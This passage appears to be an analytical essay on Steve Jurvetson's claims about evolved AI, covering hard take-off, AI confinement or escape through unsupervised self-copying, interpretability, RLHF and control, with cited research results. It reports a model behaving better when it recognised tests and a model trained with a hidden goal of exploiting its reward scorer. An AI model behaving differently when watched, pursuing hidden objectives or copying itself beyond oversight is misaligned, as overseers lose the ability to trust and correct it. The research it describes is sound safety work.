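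Drexler developed the idea at length in a later report, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He observed that studies of superintelligence usually treat AI as the mind of a rational agent, an abstraction that began as an idealised model of human decision makers. He proposed "comprehensive AI services" as an alternative. His point is best read as evidence that people have a choice about what to build. Whether developers will prefer services to agents is a separate question. Boudry and Friederich describe a wide expectation that companies will have strong incentives to build systems that understand their own situation, because such systems will be more powerful.

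### Whether irreducibility rules out a hard take-off

In a 2010 comment, Jurvetson argued that nobody need fear a "hard take off", so people would have plenty of time to notice if an evolved intelligence was unfriendly. (The surviving comments under his Google talk carry no names, but this one clarifies an objection he made in the post itself.) He assumed that intelligence greater than its makers' can come only from iterative processes with no shortcut, so "computational gestation would remain the rate limiter".

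Even if nobody can skip a step, each step may be fast. Playing the tones to Thompson's circuits took at least 250 seconds per generation, or about 14.5 days over the whole run. If each test had lasted half a millisecond instead of half a second, the same number of tests would have taken 21 minutes. Jurvetson's argument is therefore weaker for software that other software can test than for machines that must learn at the speed of the physical world.

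The number of steps can fall as well, because a better process needs fewer of them. Jurvetson allowed for this when he said that AI could improve the process, but he treated it as a reassurance. Suppose the first AI takes a year to produce its successor, and each successor works twice as fast as the one before. The waiting times are then 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on, so ten new versions arrive in just under two years, instead of the ten years they would take at a constant pace. Every version still goes through its gestation in both cases. Physical limits would eventually stop the halving, but we can't predict when from irreducibility.

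His premise that only iterative processes can go beyond their makers is also open to doubt. An AI that could predict the effects of a change would not have to try changes blindly. Boudry and Friederich expect self-improving systems to plan their successors, and the language model in AlphaEvolve already uses a little foresight when it proposes edits.

People already disagreed about how strongly such gains would compound. In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in a long series of blog posts over whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, or "foom", and they debated the question again in person in 2011. Jurvetson's comment does not settle their disagreement. Elsewhere in the same 2010 discussion, he even gave a reason to expect rapid improvement, writing that each new layer of evolution, from chemistry up to technology, moves so fast that it leaves the one before in "glacial irrelevance".

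### Confinement or release

In that discussion Jurvetson also asked whether it would be safer to let robotic AIs and genetically modified organisms loose while they were still developing, or to trust that people could keep them in industrial facilities forever. He compared the problem to immunity. Populations that evolve apart have no defences against each other's diseases, so a disease that is mild in one can devastate the other when they meet. An AI that developed in isolation might be similarly dangerous if it escaped, while early contact would let people and institutions adapt to it gradually. He also reported that some roboticists thought training in the real world would make an AI's intelligence less alien.

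Jurvetson's own 2005 argument counts against releasing AI systems, because they would then face the competitive tests of viability that he expected to produce a survival instinct. Hosts also need time to develop immunity, and they may not have enough if the AI population changes much faster than they do.

Boudry and Friederich suggest that control over an AI's reproduction is a better dividing line than whether it is confined to a facility. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated when people control its reproduction, and feral when it has escaped that control. House cats live in people's homes, but most choose their own mates, so many biologists consider them only partly domesticated. For AI, the danger would begin when systems copied themselves without supervision, with some variation among the copies, and competed for computing time and money. By this standard, an AI that copies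 itself freely inside a sealed data centre is already going feral, and an AI that millions of people use is still domesticated if only its makers can copy it.

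## Trained neural networks and the claim that interpretability will never come

From 2014, Jurvetson applied his argument about evolved systems mainly to neural networks. Soon after backing Nervana that year, he moderated a Stanford panel that included its chief executive. The panel was on deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. Jurvetson concluded that engineers now worked much like parents, who shape how a child learns without specifying what ends up in its brain, and he titled a blog post *Programming as parenting*.

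In 2015 he told Makower that deep learning lets people "evolve or grow solutions to problems", and in Stanford eCorner's *Forecasting the Future of Technology* (2015) he called it "closer to an evolutionary algorithm". He also told Makower that grown systems are less prone to catastrophic collapse than conventional infrastructure such as the electricity grid, which is brittle when something happens that nobody has tested it against. He gave no example of a grown system that held up this way, and Pomerleau's steering network, which swerved when it came to a bridge, is a counterexample.

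When Intel bought Nervana, Jurvetson wrote in his blog post *Intelligence Inside: the future of AI and computation* (2016) that engineers cannot "reverse evolve" a network the way they can reverse-engineer a designed product. Yet the same post quotes Atomwise, a drug-discovery company in his firm's portfolio, which had examined individual units in its network. Some had learned to recognise hydrogen bonding and other features that chemists study, though nobody had taught the network any chemistry. Jurvetson made a similar concession to Ferriss in 2018, saying that people can probe a trained network "a little bit" and find detectors for edges and faces. But he said he could not "tweak a few neurons" in an AI to make it smarter or able to speak French, any more than he could in a teenager.

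By October 2025 he was referring by name to interpretability, the research that tries to explain what happens inside a trained network. He told This Week in Startups that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, was working on it without meaningful progress, and that it "may never work" because people would build a better system before they had reverse-engineered the last one. He added that nobody can cut and paste a network's abilities, or draw a box around the part that speaks English and the part that does maths.

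In April 2026 he dropped the "may". He was speaking to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab about his chapter in *The Digitalist Papers*, its collection of essays on the economics of AI. According to a machine-made transcript, he made four claims:

- No one understands the systems that people are building, and this has been true of every approach to machine intelligence.
- Safety, control and interpretability are things "we imagine we want to have but we will never have".
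- A frontier AI is like a teenager. Nobody can control it, prove it safe or understand how it works, and the best its makers can do is produce a better one next time.
- RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly, is "mind control", and enough of it destroys a model's ability to reason.

His written summary in *AI and the Universal Innervation of the Economy* is milder. It says that AI's inscrutability is "constraining attempts at alignment, control and interpretability". Such attempts can be constrained and still partly succeed, as most of the evidence since 2025 shows.

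### How much of a network researchers can explain

Single units are hard to interpret because each often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network to represent the first one's activity as a much larger set of "features", most of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), using 30 million features. They then traced which features influenced which others as the model answered a question.

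In one test, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the trace, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The trace alone might have been only a plausible story, but it correctly predicted the effect of changing the features, which is evidence that the network uses them.

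The same paper addresses Jurvetson's own examples. When asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese, Haiku used many of the same features for smallness and oppositeness, along with others specific to each language. Swapping the language features changed the language of the answer. That is fairly close to tweaking a few neurons to make a system speak French, although Haiku could already use French, so the researchers were selecting an existing ability rather than adding one. They also traced how Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum's rough size, another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. The features involved are spread across many layers, so Jurvetson is right that there is no neat box around them, but people can still find them. Asking the model how it did the sum would not have revealed these pathways, because it described the carry-the-one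 method taught in school.

These examples are the successful cases. Lindsey and colleagues reported satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations covered just part of what the model was doing. Anthropic said at the time that it took a few hours of human effort to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, cites one measure of how much the features miss. When OpenAI researchers translated some of GPT-4's internal activity into 16 million features and made the model continue from the translation instead of the original, it predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that a much simpler tool, a single weighted sum of the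 network's activity, detected harmful requests better than such features did. That December the team said it was moving away from complete reverse-engineering towards narrower methods that it could test on practical problems. Its reasons differed from Jurvetson's, but he had been right to doubt that complete reverse-engineering was close.

His point about timing also has some support. When Anthropic published its study of Haiku, that model was about five months old and the company had already released a stronger one. But the tools carried over, and before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic used them to find features that were active when the model seemed to recognise a test. Suppressing these features made it misbehave somewhat more often, which suggests that some of its good behaviour depended on recognising the test. Jurvetson's distinction between process and product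 applies to interpretability too, because researchers get better at explaining models even as each explanation goes out of date.

### Changing a finished network

People can also change how a trained model behaves without retraining it. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues studied two open models with 7 and 8 billion weights. They prompted each model to show a trait, such as flattery, then to avoid it, and recorded the average internal activity in each case. The difference between the averages is the trait's "persona vector". Real vectors have thousands of values, but if a network had only two, averaging 2 and 5 with flattery and 1 and 1 without it, the vector would be (1, 4). Adding a multiple of the vector while the model runs makes it flatter more, and subtracting one makes it flatter less.

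The method worked for flattery, malice and making things up, but subtracting a vector from a finished model also lowered its score on a general knowledge test. The team got better results by adding the unwanted vector during further training. Because the added vector already supplied the trait, training changed the model's weights less in that direction. Once the team removed the vector, the model showed less of the trait, with little loss of knowledge. This supports Jurvetson's view that intervening during training is better than repairing the product, though the researchers could intervene this way only because they had found something meaningful inside the network.

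Steering is also not always the best tool. In *AxBench* (2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues compared ways of making two open models include a given concept in their answers. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than every method that altered the models' internal activity. Prompting requires no understanding of the network, so Jurvetson's argument does not rule out this form of control.

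### Moving abilities between networks

In 2006 Jurvetson held that engineers cannot transfer a part from one evolved system to another unless the systems co-evolved. Akiba, Shing and colleagues at the Tokyo company Sakana AI tested something close to this exception in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2025). They took one model that was good at Japanese and two that were good at mathematics. Other developers had made all three by further training the same base model, Mistral 7B. An evolutionary algorithm then searched for the best proportions for mixing the models' weights, layer by layer.

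On 250 mathematics problems in Japanese, the original models scored 9.6, 18.4 and 30.0 per cent, and the merged model scored 52.0 per cent. An answer counted only if it was correct and its reasoning was in Japanese, so the mathematics models lost marks for language as well as for errors. Even so, the merged model combined abilities that no single original model had.

These models had not co-evolved in the strict sense of adapting to each other. They started from the same weights and were then trained separately. But co-evolved parts are interchangeable because their interfaces match, and models that share starting weights usually still match well enough to mix. The result therefore fits the reasoning behind Jurvetson's exception. The exception also covers many models, because developers have built thousands of open models from a small number of base models.

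Other work falls outside the exception. In *BLIP-2*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) connected an image network to a language model that other people had trained separately. They left both unchanged and trained only a small network of 188 million weights to connect them. The combination beat an earlier system with 80 billion weights by 8.7 percentage points on a test of questions about pictures. Training had found a working interface of the kind Jurvetson thought engineers would first need to understand. However, the team reused whole networks, and merging blends whole sets of weights. Neither method cuts a single ability out of one network and pastes it into another, so his 2025 remark is harder to refute than his 2006 one.

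### What a readable network costs

In 2006 a commenter suggested making evolution work through interfaces that people define, though this would hamper the search somewhat. OpenAI later tried a version of this idea. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models while forcing most of their weights to be zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

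One task was to complete Python code by closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. In a sparse model, one unit detects a quotation mark and another registers which kind it is. A later component copies the kind from the opening mark to the end of the string. A person can follow the whole mechanism. Over a set of simple tasks like this one, the parts of the network needed for each task were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of similar quality.

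This partly answers Jurvetson's objection that a designer would have to lay out the whole architecture in advance. The researchers limited the number of connections but did not decide what any of the parts should do. But the commenter was right that readability requires a trade-off. The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, and the team struggled to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Making the models larger improved the balance between ability and readability, so the penalty is not necessarily fixed. Still, no company could afford to build a frontier model with that much extra computing.

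Some kinds of legibility reduce performance less. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1, which writes out its working before it answers, the working sometimes mixed languages. DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language and reported only a slight loss of performance. The reward makes the working easier to read but does not guarantee that it accurately describes the computation, as Haiku's explanation of its addition shows.

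### Whether human feedback cripples reasoning

In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second network learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the model to score well with that second network. Jurvetson told This Week in Startups that the more of this "mind control" developers add late in training, the more they damage the model's reasoning.

The best experimental support for Jurvetson comes from *Safety Tax* (2025), by Huang, Hu and colleagues. They took a 32-billion-weight model that reasoned well but often answered harmful requests, and trained it further on one of two sets of safe answers. One set contained flat refusals, each with one short sentence of thought, and the other contained answers with longer reasoning.

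| Model | Harmful answers | Average accuracy on three reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| After training on answers with longer reasoning | 30.8% | 56.3% |
| After training on flat refusals | 0.8% | 32.5% |

Training on flat refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers but halved accuracy, which is roughly what Jurvetson describes. However, the team trained the model to imitate examples rather than using RLHF, and the size of the loss depended heavily on those examples. A model trained to answer after one sentence of reasoning may simply be learning to reason less.

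OpenAI measured the effect of RLHF more directly in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Across a set of exams, the model averaged 73.7 per cent before RLHF and 74.0 per cent after it. RLHF made the model worse at estimating how likely its answers were to be correct, but did not cause a general loss of ability.

DeepSeek's results support the same conclusion. Its base model solved 15.6 per cent of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers raised this to 71.0 per cent. The final R1, which had more reasoning training as well as training on human preferences about helpfulness and harm, reached 79.8 per cent. The preference training may not have caused any of that last gain, but it plainly didn't cripple the model. Safety training did lower R1's score on a set of factual questions in Chinese, because the model refused to answer some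 of them. It scored 63.7 per cent, and DeepSeek put the score without that training at over 70 per cent. A user would notice the refusals, but refusing to answer is different from being unable to reason. The leading models of 2026 still get a great deal of training beyond the base model, including training on preferences, and they reason far better than GPT-4 did.

Jurvetson's alternative is Elon Musk's idea of a "truth-seeking" AI. Jurvetson may have a financial interest in it. In Foresight Institute's *Moonshots @ Vision Weekend USA 2025* (2026), he named Musk's company xAI as a possible exception to his firm's habit of avoiding crowded AI investments, which implies that the firm has a stake. Truth-seeking doesn't avoid the problem either, since developers still have to reward a model for seeking the truth, and on disputed questions someone has to decide which answers to reward.

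### Control without full understanding

In 2025 Jurvetson recommended "parenting and policing" for AI. By policing he meant checking what goes into a model and what comes out, and blocking anything dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested filters of this kind on 10,000 prompts designed to get a model to give forbidden help, such as instructions for chemical weapons. The filters cut the share of prompts that succeeded from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. They also increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and computation by about 24 per cent. This is far from proof of safety, but it is a large gain in control by the method Jurvetson favours.

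The comparison with a teenager also underrates what developers can do. Unlike parents, they can copy a model, run a test on the same copy thousands of times, record all its internal activity, then change one feature and repeat the test. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model with the hidden aim of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find the problem. The three teams that could inspect the model and its training data succeeded, and the team that could only converse with it failed. The successful teams searched the training data as well as using interpretability, so the result is evidence for the value of access in general rather than interpretability alone.

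Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agrees with most of Jurvetson's diagnosis. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he wrote that developers do not understand how their own creations work, that this is unprecedented in the history of technology, and that such systems are "grown" more than built, a description he credits to his co-founder Chris Olah. He also worries that capability will advance faster than understanding, but he treats this as a reason to speed up interpretability research, and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027. In September 2026, VandeHei and Allen reported in *Behind the Curtain* that leading AI developers still admit they cannot fully control their systems because they don't fully understand them.

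Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, takes a position between the two. In a passage quoted in Henry's *Whatever the Odds* (2026), he is optimistic that interpretability can "*demonstrate* misalignment", but says that "failure to do so tells us little". Finding a feature for deceiving users would be alarming, but finding none might only mean that the tools had missed it, which is quite possible when they explain a quarter of prompts. Nanda doubts that any current line of research will provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, but he thinks interpretability is still worth the investment because it helps with the systems that come before superintelligence.

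Nanda's view fits the results better than Jurvetson's "never", which would need an argument that no future method could work. Jurvetson's most concrete argument, from 2025, is that better models will keep arriving before anyone has explained the old ones. But better tools could reduce the hours each explanation takes, and developers could release new models more slowly.
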